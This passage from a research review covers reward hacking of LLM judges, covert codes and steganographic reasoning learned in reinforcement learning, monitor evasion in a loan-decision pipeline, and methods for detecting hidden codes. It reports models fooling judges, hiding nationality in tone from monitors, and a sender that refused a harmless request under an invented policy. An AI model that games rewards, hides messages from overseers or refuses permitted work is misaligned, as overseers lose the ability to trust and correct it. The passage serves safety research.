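| Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 |
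| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 |

Within each family, the sender fooled the larger judge less often. Size is a poor guide across families, since the final fooled fraction ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Over all 12 pairings, this fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and only −0.30 with the gap in skill between judge and sender.

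Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance are also evidence against the gap explaining how quickly exploitation happens. The gap was larger for the smaller sender with the 3B Qwen judge than for the bigger sender with the 7B judge, so if the gap set the speed, the smaller sender should have exploited its judge no sooner. But the fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 steps with the 3B judge and 90 with the 7B judge. That threshold exaggerates the difference, because the 7B judge's fooled fraction levelled off just below it, but at a threshold of 0.3 the pairings still took 17 and 45 steps. The other comparison went the same way.

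The evidence favours the judge's own ability but is inconclusive. With only 12 pairings, some of which share a judge or a sender, Wang could not statistically separate the effect of AUC from that of the gap. Only one judge was smaller than its sender, and it solved about as many problems as its sender, so the experiment provides little evidence about clearly outmatched judges, the case Kenton and colleagues had in mind.

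The effect of the sender's size was mixed. Against the 7B Qwen judge, the larger sender reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 sooner, but the two senders reached 0.3 at about the same time. Against the 3B judge, the larger sender reached 0.3 later than the smaller one. Both senders were small, so we can't infer from these results what a much more capable sender would do.

Wang also tried to predict exploitation from measurements made before training. He screened eight predictors on the first eight pairings, chose the one that best matched their outcomes, and recorded its predictions before looking at runs with three new judges. The chosen predictor ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while plain AUC ordered all three correctly. A random guess would put three judges in the right order one time in six, so the test was inconclusive.

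Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairings. The larger sender's accuracy rose by 5.4 points in a control that rewarded correct answers, so the judges caused its failure to improve in the pairings. The smaller sender did not clearly improve under either reward.

### Exploits that also work on other judges

The exploits in Wang's runs were mostly fluent but wrong solutions. In one, the sender correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted it. The answer contains an addition error but no secret signal. Judges that struggle to check arithmetic may all miss the same error, in which case the exploit would resemble a public encoding more than a private one.

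Such answers transferred to other judges to varying degrees. When Wang showed a Llama judge wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge, it accepted few more than it normally would. Answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges partly transferred. In Zhou's experiment, training raised the share of wrong answers accepted by a Llama judge from 48% to 57%, and by a Gemma judge from 76% to 92%, although neither judge was used in training.

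Requiring several judges to agree did not solve this problem. Ensembles of listeners had helped in the reference game, but Zhou's judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. Training directly against a reward that required approval from Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges raised the share of wrong answers accepted by all three from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the ensemble also rose, from 56% to 85%. A held-out judge can therefore approve an exploit for the same reason as the training judge.

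A sender can learn to produce outputs that even a much stronger judge scores too highly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges of up to 14 billion parameters to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and used them to train senders on general requests. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, every sender's reward kept rising, but its scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it either. With judges that reasoned first, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that one sender had learned to refuse a harmless request, invent a policy forbidding it, and add a note praising the refusal. On a separate benchmark where GPT-4.1 compared answers, this 8-billion-parameter sender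 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash at creative writing about 90% of the time.

Changing how the judge works can help more than using a different model as the judge. Zhou told a judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the sender's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when told only to recompute the answer. A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its own error rate limits how often this can happen. The method therefore requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be matched exactly. On programming problems, the method made the smallest judge worse. Kenton and colleagues instead trained a critic to argue against each solution, which kept the judge's verdicts tied to correctness for much longer. But without a limit on the length of its critiques, the critic learned to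 exploit the judge.

### Predicting which weakness training will exploit

Testing a judge alone does not show which of its weaknesses a sender will learn to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied judges that compare an answer with the correct one. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which made it more accurate on ordinary answers. After about 450 iterations of training against this judge, the sender began to collect rewards by writing a single symbol such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The original judge also accepted such strings at high rates in direct tests, but the sender never exploited this weakness in training. Huang and colleagues suggested that their sender was not strong enough to do so.

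Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more specific explanation: training can reinforce a pattern only if the sender produces it and the judge accepts it. They call how often the starting sender produces a pattern its propensity, p, and how often the judge wrongly accepts it the false-positive rate, f. With N answers per training step, the pattern should initially earn

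N × p × f

rewards per step, which they call its exposure. They predicted that the sender would exploit the pattern with the highest exposure first.

The researchers tested this on 14 kinds of pattern, including "{", the bare opening "Thought process:", and claims that the answer is correct. The sender, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced these patterns by itself, so the researchers first trained it to produce them in a short round of fine-tuning. To vary propensity without changing the judge, they made three versions of the starting sender. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4% for the third. Before the main training, they measured propensity from 4,000 answers for each combination of starting sender and problem pool, and measured each judge's false-positive rates on 471 problems.

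The 24 core runs covered every combination of four judges, two problem pools (one hard, one easy) and the three starting senders. Another nine runs used three new judges on the hard problems. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 256 answers per step and no KL penalty. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

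Exploitation occurred in 12 of these 33 runs. The table compares methods for predicting it. The ranking score is the probability that a method ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one in the core runs. Guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Prediction based on | Ranking score, core runs | First exploited pattern named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 | 12 of 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 | 6 of 12 |
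| Propensity alone | 0.847 | 2 of 12 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 | – |

Many patterns were easy to rule out because the judge almost never accepted them, which inflated the ranking score for the false-positive rate alone. Exposure was much better than the false-positive rate alone at the harder task of identifying the winning pattern. In five of the 12 runs, the winning pattern had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate. On the three new judges, exposure had a ranking score of 0.995, compared with 0.979 for the false-positive rate alone.

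A further test used starting senders with only two planted patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In one run, the sender produced a claim of authority ("my advanced algorithms") 2.13% of the time, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems. The sender produced an empty explanation 0.59% of the time, and the judge accepted it on 90%. The researchers correctly predicted that the claim would win because its exposure was higher, at 3.3 rewards per step compared with 1.4, even though the explanation fooled the judge more easily. Predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs of this kind. In four other runs, the researchers used a rule to block one pattern, imitating a patch to the judge, and the predictions were correct in three.

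Exposure also helped predict when exploitation would begin. Exploitation typically began after a pattern had been rewarded a few hundred times, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. The researchers' fitted formula predicts onset near step 140 for an exposure of 2 and near step 67 for an exposure of 4. In the six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation began earlier than the central prediction but within the stated range. The formula predicts onset only for the first pattern exploited, and in several runs another pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it.

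Difficulty mattered as well, because the algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward with the rewards for other answers to the same problem. With eight answers per problem, of which the judge accepts a share q, an accepted answer gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

This is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers and 0.7 when it accepts 64%, roughly its acceptance rates on hard and easy problems. The sender exploited the judge on hard problems in seven of the 12 matched pairs of core runs, and on easy problems in none. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which could explain part of the difference.

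These results help explain what Huang and colleagues saw. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original judge accepted it on 13%. Senders trained from the same starting points on the same hard problems learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The judges' accuracy was misleading because it was measured on ordinary answers, which hardly ever contain the strings used as exploits. In Wang's runs, the exploits were ordinary wrong answers, which is probably why a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was more informative there.

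### Why a weak receiver is not enough

Two checks by Lyu and colleagues show the role of propensity most directly. In one, they built a judge to accept every answer that was not in the usual box, and the sender began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. In the other, they trained a sender without planted patterns against the fine-tuned judge that Huang and colleagues had found so easy to exploit. Only five of the sender's 76,800 answers matched any of the 14 patterns, and it did not go on to exploit the judge. Three more runs without planted patterns, against the most vulnerable of the core judges, gave the same result. In all four runs, the judge had weaknesses, but the sender hardly ever produced answers that would have revealed them.

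In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they added a bonus to a judge's score for a known feature, such as self-praise or a particular format. Their sender exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. The researchers suspect that the sender rarely produced the feature in the other two, and that it might have found the bonus with longer training.

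The timing of exploitation depends on training settings as well as propensity. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied programming tasks with loopholes in the tests and no model as judge. Cheating did not always become dominant sooner in senders that cheated more often at the start. The order of the problems, the number of attempts at each and the learning rate all changed the timing. The exposure forecasts held most of these settings constant, so the same formula may not give the right step if a developer changes them.

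Although "{" is rare, a sender can exploit a judge without planted examples. In Wang's runs, the smaller sender got about three quarters of its answers wrong in the first ten steps, and the 3B Qwen judge initially accepted 27% of wrong answers, or about 13 in each batch of 64. By comparison, Lyu and colleagues' unplanted patterns would have earned less than 0.03 rewards per batch of 256, even from a judge that accepted them all. Wang's sender was already making the kind of mistake that the judge missed, so it did not have to discover an odd string.

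In the loan pipeline, too, the summariser may never happen to write a strange string that would sway the deciding model. But it already writes both "steady" and "stable", so the lender can't rely on rarity to prevent a code based on that choice.

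## When training finds a hidden code and when it does not

A receiver's existing reactions make a code possible, but reinforcement learning can find the code only through messages that the sender writes. One sender in the previous section never exploited a vulnerable judge because it hardly ever wrote the strings that the judge wrongly accepted. How easily training finds a code also depends on what the code has to do. In recent experiments, a model took about a hundred training steps to learn to hide a short message it had been given, but it usually failed to learn to hide a step-by-step calculation. The loan summariser has the easier task of hiding information it has been given, since the application states the applicant's nationality.

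### Early attempts

Yu, Mu and Goodman (2022), in *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games*, added an eavesdropper to the kind of game that Wang and colleagues used. A speaker and a listener had to learn to refer to things without revealing the answer to the eavesdropper. The pair developed covert signals when they had extra training time or had shared knowledge about the eavesdropper. They also used fewer distinct messages, and more of those messages had several meanings.

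Both players were learning, so the listener could learn to understand whatever the speaker tried. With a fixed listener, extra time would still give the speaker more chances to find a wording that works. Shared knowledge would help less, because a fixed listener can use it only if that knowledge already affects how it responds to messages.

Two quick experiments with language models in 2023 failed to produce even a one-bit code. In one, reinforcement learning trained GPT-2-large to write reviews that secretly conveyed "red" or "blue", while a small classifier learned to tell them apart. After 200 steps of 128 reviews each, the classifier still did no better than chance, and a weaker KL penalty made no difference. In the other, GPT-3.5 wrote answers that were supposed to reveal whether the user was young or old. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the answers that a classifier labeled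 correctly and in which GPT-4 found no obvious hint. The classifier again did no better than chance. Without the GPT-4 filter, the model's answers contained obvious hints, and the classifier was right more than 70% of the time.

The researchers treated these failures as weak evidence. They had spent a couple of days on the work and thought a better training setup would very likely succeed. Neither experiment included a condition in which a hidden code did form, so the failures could mean that such codes are hard to learn or just that the training was too weak.

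The first failure is even less informative about fixed receivers. The colour had no natural connection to the reviews, so the sender and classifier had to develop a convention together. A sender with a fixed receiver can instead use the receiver's existing reactions.

### Passing on a message and hiding a calculation

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compared two tasks. In the messaging task, the prompt gave the model a short series of zeros and ones, which it had to record in unobtrusive features of its answer to an unrelated question. In the hidden reasoning task, the prompt gave a series of instructions to keep or flip a value that started at zero. The model had to work out the value after each instruction and record it in the same way, so that its answer would also serve as a scratchpad.

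They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with GRPO and no KL penalty, using 64 answers per step. In most runs, the prompt explained the code and a program decoded the answers. The reward was the share of values decoded correctly, reduced if a monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated the answer suspicious. The monitor was not given the code. On ordinary mathematics questions, an answer with the worst suspicion score kept a tenth of its reward for accuracy.

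The table shows how well the model recorded the values, except in the last two rows, which give the accuracy of a single final value. Guessing would score 50% in every row.

| Cover text and code | What training rewarded | Messaging | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers, code supplied | Each of 5 values | Nearly perfect in about 100 steps | 69% after 760 steps |
| Mathematics answers, model designs the code | Each of 10 values | 99% within 140 steps | 54% to 59% from step 100 to step 280 |
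| Packing problem, code supplied | Each of 9 values | – | 100% in about 20 steps |
| Packing problem, code supplied | Only the final value | – | 54% on average over 40 steps |
| Packing problem, code supplied, 397-billion-parameter model | Only the final value | – | 100% by step 30 |

The 69% is an average of very different results. The model recorded the first value correctly but was near chance from the third onwards. Schulz and colleagues think it worked out the first few values internally and wrote them down, but didn't read them back to calculate the next one. The messaging runs faced the same monitor, so pressure from the monitor doesn't explain the failure. The reasoning run also learned to avoid suspicion early on, and its average suspicion score fell from 6.2 to the minimum of 1.

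The model could do each part of the task separately. It learned almost immediately when it could write its calculation in openly unintelligible text and had no question to answer. Schulz and colleagues suggest that combining the parts is difficult because the model has to read the previous value, update it, encode the result and continue a sensible answer in the single pass through the network that produces each token. They did not test this explanation.

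The packing problem removes one of those demands. The model has to try several random selections of items for a bag with limited capacity and report the best. Since the selections are supposed to be arbitrary, the model can use them to record values without making its answer worse. To check that the model used this hidden record, the researchers altered one value and let the model continue. In the two successful packing runs, 84% and 71% of the later values were consistent with the altered value, so the model was mostly relying on the record.

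### Why a single reward at the end is harder to learn from

When training rewarded only the final value, the smaller model learned nothing in 40 steps. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that the model updates each value from the one before it and gets each update right with probability a, independently of the others. Two errors cancel out, so after nine updates the final value is right with probability

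½ + ½(2a − 1)⁹.

Improving a from 50% to 80% raises this only from 50% to 50.5%, and even at 90% it is just 57%. A model that has learned most of the skill therefore gets almost no extra reward. Rewarding every value avoids the problem because the model can learn the values one at a time.

The 397-billion-parameter model succeeded anyway. It also learned to record the intermediate values perfectly, although it was not rewarded for recording them. But its answers still looked more suspicious than those of the smaller model rewarded on every value. Its suspicion score averaged 5.2 and was around 4 and still falling when training stopped, compared with 1.2 for the smaller model. In all the packing runs, an answer with the worst suspicion score still kept half of its reward for accuracy. The prompt described the code, so the larger model learned that the code was useful, not how to construct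 one.

A one-bit payload avoids this difficulty because even a slight change of tone in favour of Welsh applicants raises the loan summariser's average reward. One reward per summary is therefore enough for training to improve the code gradually.

### What these runs imply for a fixed receiver

The program that decoded the supplied codes acted as a perfectly reliable fixed receiver, because every change in the sender's wording changed the decoded value. Real receivers react far less reliably, so the messaging result shows how quickly a model can learn to use a code when it knows the code's rule and the code has a large effect.

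The explicit rule and the reliable decoder may matter more than the amount of training. The Qwen experiment used about 6,400 answers (about 100 steps of 64), while the failed GPT-2 experiment used 25,600 reviews. But Qwen is also a much stronger model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from the rule and the decoder.

In the runs where the model designed its own code, the decoder was the same model in a fresh context. It received the answer and a description of the code. Schulz and colleagues do not specify whether the decoder kept its original weights or changed along with the sender. Either way, these runs show that a sender can learn to devise a code and follow it, but not that a receiver would respond if, like the loan receiver, it got no description of the code.

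The failures at hidden reasoning are reassuring about whether a model can conceal its own working from a monitor. They give the lender little reassurance about hidden codes, because the summariser would need hidden reasoning only if it had to work out the payload in several steps and had nowhere else to do so.

A model that fails to learn hidden reasoning through reinforcement learning may still be capable of it. Schulz and colleagues also fine-tuned six models on examples that used the code correctly, so the models did not have to find it themselves. On a slightly harder calculation with nine values, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed 500 steps to reach 95% accuracy at messaging and 10,200 steps at hidden reasoning. Other models that learned both needed 2.4 to 10 times as many steps for hidden reasoning as for messaging, and several never learned hidden reasoning within the training budget.

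Qwen's progress was also abrupt. It first got a complete series right at step 4,300, and it got fewer than 10% right until about step 9,500. Within roughly 900 more steps, it was getting over 90% right. A developer who had stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that the model could not learn the task.

### A tone code that nobody supplied

In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model had to find a code by itself. Accepting applicants only when their income exceeded their expenses matched the stored answers 70% of the time, while nationality predicted them every time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

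Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's reward well above 0.4, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. To confirm that nationality caused the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the stored answer. The model's reward dropped sharply. The results come from five training runs.

The monitor may not have caused the model to hide the code. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still conveyed nationality through tone, without mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues think that Gemini tended to avoid the subject before training, and that this tendency shaped which strategies it tried. If so, a developer who removed the monitor from the reward might get the same covert code.

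Because the same model wrote the summaries and made the decisions, the decision-maker could adapt to the summaries during training. To estimate how much that mattered, the researchers gave the summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash and calculated

(trained model's reward − frozen model's reward) / trained model's reward.

Early in training this figure was low, meaning that the frozen model did nearly as well with the summaries as the trained one. The researchers conclude that the sender was exploiting reactions the model already had, as a public tone code would. Later the figure rose to about 50%. They interpret this as a second stage in which the sender coordinated with the decision-maker and moved from a public encoding to a private one, which somewhat reduced the frozen model's performance.

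The evidence for the second stage is only suggestive. The advantage was also about 50% for a version of the model trained to write neutral summaries, which had no code and gained its advantage by learning to decide well. The decision-maker in the main experiment could likewise have gained by learning exactly how doubtful a summary had to sound before it should reject, without any private signal. The same 50% advantage can also correspond to different levels of accuracy. If the main model's reward was close to 1, the frozen model earned about 0.5, which means 75% of its decisions were correct. With a neutral model earning 0.4, the frozen model earned about 0.2, or 60% correct. On those rough figures, the frozen model was still picking up some information about nationality late in training.

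A fixed receiver could not take part in the second stage that Farquhar and colleagues describe, but the sender could still exploit a quirk in the receiver's weights.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a fixed receiver. They gave each summary to a frozen decision-maker and based part of the summary's reward on the outcome of its decision. The sender quickly learned to put nationality into the tone, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality even though it was never told the nationality. This is the closest of these experiments to the lender's pipeline. Ordinary rewards produced the code without anyone giving one to the sender or describing one to the receiver.

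### Ending the reward for what the receiver does

The test with a frozen decision-maker was a warning about how to apply the method that the researchers propose, *myopic optimization*. Let r₁ be the reward for the summary itself, which in the main experiment is the monitor's penalty, and r₂ the reward for the later decision. Ordinary training adjusts the summary to increase

r₁ + E[r₂],

where E[r₂] is the average reward for the decisions that follow. Myopic training adjusts the summary to increase r₁ alone and uses r₂ only to adjust the decision. In practice, the researchers split each episode into two one-step episodes before updating the model. A warmer tone for Welsh applicants then earns the sender nothing, however much it affects the decision.

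In the loan experiment, the method produced the result the lender would want without anyone having to detect the tone code or tell the model to avoid it. The model scored about as high as a model can without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality barely changed its reward. The monitor's penalties stayed negligible.

With myopic training, the model's reward ended near 0.4, while ordinary training went well beyond that. Here the lost reward came entirely from a bias that the lender rejects, but myopic training would also miss useful strategies whose value nobody could see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They doubt that myopic training would have found it.

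Myopic training hurts performance more when the receiver is fixed. In the main experiment, the decision step kept learning, so the pipeline could improve even though the summaries got no credit for good decisions. A frozen receiver doesn't learn, so any improvement has to come from the sender. If a myopic sender's only reward is the monitor's rating, an empty summary gets the highest reward. The developer therefore has to add an *approval* reward, in which an overseer scores how useful a summary looks without seeing what the receiver does with it.

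The choice of overseer can bring a hidden code back. Using the frozen model's decisions as the approval score restored the tone code, because the sender was again rewarded for what the receiver did. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an overseer who predicts outcomes too well could cause the same problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a summary would do, traders might notice the hint about nationality, correctly expect a high reward, and bid up the approval. An overseer who asks only whether the summary sets out the relevant facts gives the sender less reason to hide anything. But myopic training does not stop the sender from exploiting this overseer's judgment with a single message. Myopic training also removes only the incentive for a code, so a code the sender already uses may survive.

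In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They also concluded that developers who include a monitor in the reward should not use ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning unless they can tolerate encoded reasoning. This applies to a lender that penalises references to nationality during training.

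### A replication that saw only the tone code

Anwar and colleagues repeated the loan task with Qwen-2.5-7B, using the same biased rule. They deliberately trained the summariser to use the tone code, so their experiment does not test whether a model would find it unaided. The trained model made the decision stored in the code in 88% of cases. The original model, which had never learned the code, did so equally often, and the steganographic gap was not positive.

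When the researchers asked the two models for the applicant's nationality instead, the trained model was right 44% of the time and the original 46%, no better than guessing. Both models could act on the tone but could not name what it stood for. Anyone who knew that the stored answer was "accept" for every Welsh applicant could have guessed nationality from the decisions correctly 88% of the time.

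The researchers saw no later move to a private code, and attribute this to differences in model ability and training stability. Their result therefore supports the finding of a public code without contradicting the finding of a private one. The result is also weaker evidence about receivers from other model families, because the original model was a direct ancestor of the sender.

### Conditions that help a code to form

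When the receiver is fixed, the strength of its existing reaction to a cue probably matters most. If a doubtful tone lowers the acceptance rate from 65% to 35%, detecting that difference at conventional error rates would take about 40 runs of each version, compared with about 4,400 for the three-point difference between "steady" and "stable". Training does not require statistical significance, and it can adjust many word choices at once, but random variation in the rewards slows it in a similar way. A sender should therefore usually find a strong public cue such as tone long before a weak private one. That would fit the order of the two stages Farquhar and colleagues describe.

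Free choices in the text help training find a hidden code because the sender can vary them without losing reward for anything else. In the packing problem, those choices were part of the task. A loan summary also has many, such as which missing document to mention or whether to call a $5,000 loan small. A developer could reduce them by requiring a fixed form with one field for each fact, but the summary would lose whatever the free text added. Schulz and colleagues warn that the records of AI agents are full of arbitrary choices, such as the names of variables in a program.

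Frequent rewards matter more as the payload grows. The smaller Qwen model learned a nine-step hidden calculation only when it was rewarded for each value, but the loan code formed with one decision per summary. Scoring many parts of a task separately may therefore make complex codes easier to learn, while scoring only the final outcome gives little protection against simple ones.

Long training gives a sender more chances to find weak reactions, and some skills appear only after thousands of steps with no visible progress. But long training is not sufficient, as the 760-step run at hidden reasoning shows. Negative results are therefore hard to interpret unless the same setup can find some code. Schulz and colleagues' messaging runs provided this check by showing that a hidden message could form with the model, monitor and training algorithm they used. A developer could run a similar check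 by briefly training a separate copy of the sender with a direct reward for conveying the payload to the receiver. If that copy also finds nothing, the absence of a code in the real run may be due more to the training settings than to the pipeline.

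## Testing for a code by replaying messages

An investigator who suspects a hidden code usually starts by reading the messages or asking another model to read them. This can catch open references to the payload, but Anwar and colleagues point out that a message with hidden content can look entirely normal, and that strange text can be a harmless by-product of training. When the receiver is fixed, the investigator can also reword logged messages, replay them, and check whether the receiver's decisions change.

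### What the text alone can reveal

In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin defined the security of a hidden message by comparing two probability distributions over texts. One, P_cover, describes innocent texts, and the other, P_stego, describes texts with hidden content. In the version that Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, uses, a code is ε-secure if

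D(P_cover ‖ P_stego) ≤ ε,

where D is the KL divergence, also called relative entropy. Anwar and colleagues put the distributions in the opposite order, which can change the value of ε but not the limit that follows from it. If ε is zero, the two distributions are identical and the code is perfectly secure.

A monitor that sees only text has to flag some texts and pass the rest. The share of coded texts it flags can exceed the share of innocent texts it flags by no more than the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance, so

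true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + √(ε/2).

If ε is 0.005 nats, a monitor that flags 1% of innocent texts can catch at most 6% of coded ones. The divergences of independent messages add up, so judging 100 such messages together raises the total divergence to 0.5 nats and the limit to 51%. With only 25 of those messages, the limit is 26%.

A perfectly secure code stays hidden no matter how many messages the monitor reads. The two-word code is an example, because a sender using it writes each word exactly as often as an honest sender that picks at random.

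Even for a less secure code, the monitor needs a sample of innocent text for comparison. Anwar and colleagues argue that collecting such a sample of language models' written reasoning is circular, because choosing innocent examples requires already knowing which texts hide something. Ordinary reasoning also varies a lot between models and training methods. A developer could use what the sender wrote before training, but training also changes the sender's style in ways unrelated to any code.

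Ghanem proposes a detector that looks beyond the text. It combines five kinds of evidence:

- statistical dependence between what agents write and how things turn out
- whether results change when someone shuffles the agents' identities
- differences from innocent text
- the timing of messages
- the pattern of calls to outside tools

A program turns these into one score and sets the alarm threshold so that only 1% or 0.1% of episodes known to be innocent would exceed it. Ghanem also plans to test the detector against an adversary that keeps changing its code to lower the score. He labels every figure in his results tables an illustrative placeholder, to be replaced by measurements, so the paper offers a design and a mathematical limit but no measured error rates.

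The calibration step is still useful when the receiver is fixed. A developer can produce innocent episodes by running the version of the sender from before training through the same pipeline, and needs at least 99 of them to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues test for hidden content by what readers can do with a message. They compare the receiver with a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. The investigator chooses an auditing task with known answers and a way to score them. Let U_R(C) be the receiver's best achievable average score when it sees only the context C, and U_R(C, M) its best score when it also sees the message M. The receiver's gain from the message is

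G_R = U_R(C, M) − U_R(C).

If G_S is the comparison model's gain, calculated in the same way, the steganographic gap is

Δ = G_R − G_S.

Dividing the difference in gains, G_R − G_S, by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap, 1 − G_S/G_R. It is 0 when both models gain equally and 1 when only the receiver gains.

To validate the measure, the researchers trained three versions of a model to track a coin through a series of flips while writing out their reasoning. One used ordinary words, another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the third could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. One version acted as the receiver and another as the comparison model, and both had to state the coin's final position from the receiver's reasoning.

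The normalised gap was 0.92 when the receiver used four codewords and the comparison model knew none, and about zero when the two models were the same version. In two other pairings, the comparison model was unfamiliar with two of the receiver's codewords. The gap was 0.70 when the comparison model knew no codewords and the receiver used two, but 0.29 when the comparison model knew two and the receiver used four. An investigator therefore can't predict the gap by counting unfamiliar codewords. These receivers had learned their codes in training and were reading their own writing, so the experiment does not show how well a fixed receiver would do.

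The gap also depends on the auditing task. In one experiment, the comparison model read reasoning in a simple cipher that scrambled letters but left digits alone, while the receiver read the original. The gap was near zero when the task was to answer the test question, because the digits were enough to answer it. The gap was large when the task was to detect remarks about being evaluated, which the researchers had inserted into some of the texts. Anwar and colleagues also prove that for any finite list of auditing tasks, some hidden payload would produce no gap on any of them. They suggest using a set of tasks based on specific threats.

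A poor choice of comparison model can create or hide a gap. When the researchers compared a 14-billion-parameter receiver with a 3-billion-parameter model, the gap was negative for lightly enciphered text, because the weaker model had more to gain from reading another model's reasoning. Giving a comparison model more time to reason about the coin task reduced the gap, because the model more often worked out what "Sun" and "Moon" meant.

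Unfamiliar style can also inflate the gap. The researchers trained models to use six codes in loan summaries and compared them with a model that had seen only ordinary summaries. The gap ranged from 27 to 52 percentage points. It was largest for a code that put headings in capitals for one nationality and in lower case for the other, but hidden information didn't account for all of that gap. When the comparison model first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which cut the gap to about 35 points.

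A receiver that recognises the audit might also answer badly on purpose, even when it understands the message, which lowers G_R and closes the gap. Anwar and colleagues concede this but think it is harder than underperforming on an ordinary test. A receiver that ignored the message would look suspicious, so it would have to do about as well as the comparison model. The investigator can make that difficult by keeping the comparison model secret or using several.

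When a fixed receiver is part of a working pipeline, the investigator can avoid part of this problem by replaying real prompts and measuring the decision the receiver makes in normal use. A real prompt gives the receiver little sign that it is being tested, whereas a new question about nationality might reveal the test. The normal decision is also more relevant. In the loan replication by Anwar and colleagues, the models acted on the tone, but an audit that only asked about nationality would have found nothing.

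### Partner-Outsider Positive Listening

Denamganaï measures positive listening, meaning whether a listener acts on a message, without choosing a separate auditing task. Earlier researchers had measured it by changing or removing a message and recording how the listener's actions changed. Lowe and colleagues (2019) warned against blanking messages out, because a listener may behave oddly on input unlike what it normally sees. Jaques and colleagues (2019) instead compared a listener's response with its average response over other messages the speaker might have sent. Removing or replacing a message changes its wording and meaning together. Denamganaï rewords the message but keeps its meaning, so any change in the listener's actions comes from the wording.

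Let π_L(· | h, m) be the probabilities with which listener L takes each action after history h and message m, and let Π(m) be a paraphrase of m. The listener's sensitivity to wording is

PL(L) = average over turns of TV(π_L(· | h, m), π_L(· | h, Π(m))),

where TV is the total variation distance, equal to half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if rewording changes nothing and 1 if the listener never takes the same action after the two versions. Partner-Outsider Positive Listening is the difference

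PL(B) − PL(C),

where B is the partner for whom the message is meant and C is an outsider in the same position. In the main design, the outsider is a fresh copy of the partner's model, with the same role and public history but without the partner's private instructions and notes.

Denamganaï tested this in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, all played by the model DeepSeek v4-flash. Each seller could send one message an hour to the other sellers. In markets with a code, the partner had instructions to read a particular seller's message as "hold your price" if it began with S and "lower it" if it began with L. A script supplied that seller's messages, using short remarks about the market that each had an S version and an L version with the same meaning. Each of the five market conditions had ten markets, from which Denamganaï sampled 40 hours to replay.

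Claude Haiku 5.5, acting as a text-only monitor, judged each market once from the scripted seller's messages alone and once from all the sellers' messages. The table splits the last condition by whether the seller's openly stated intention agreed with the code. The outsider in these results was also told the partner's previous price, which any seller could have observed.

| Market | Partner–outsider gap (95% interval) | Flagged from the scripted seller's messages | Flagged from all messages |
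|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
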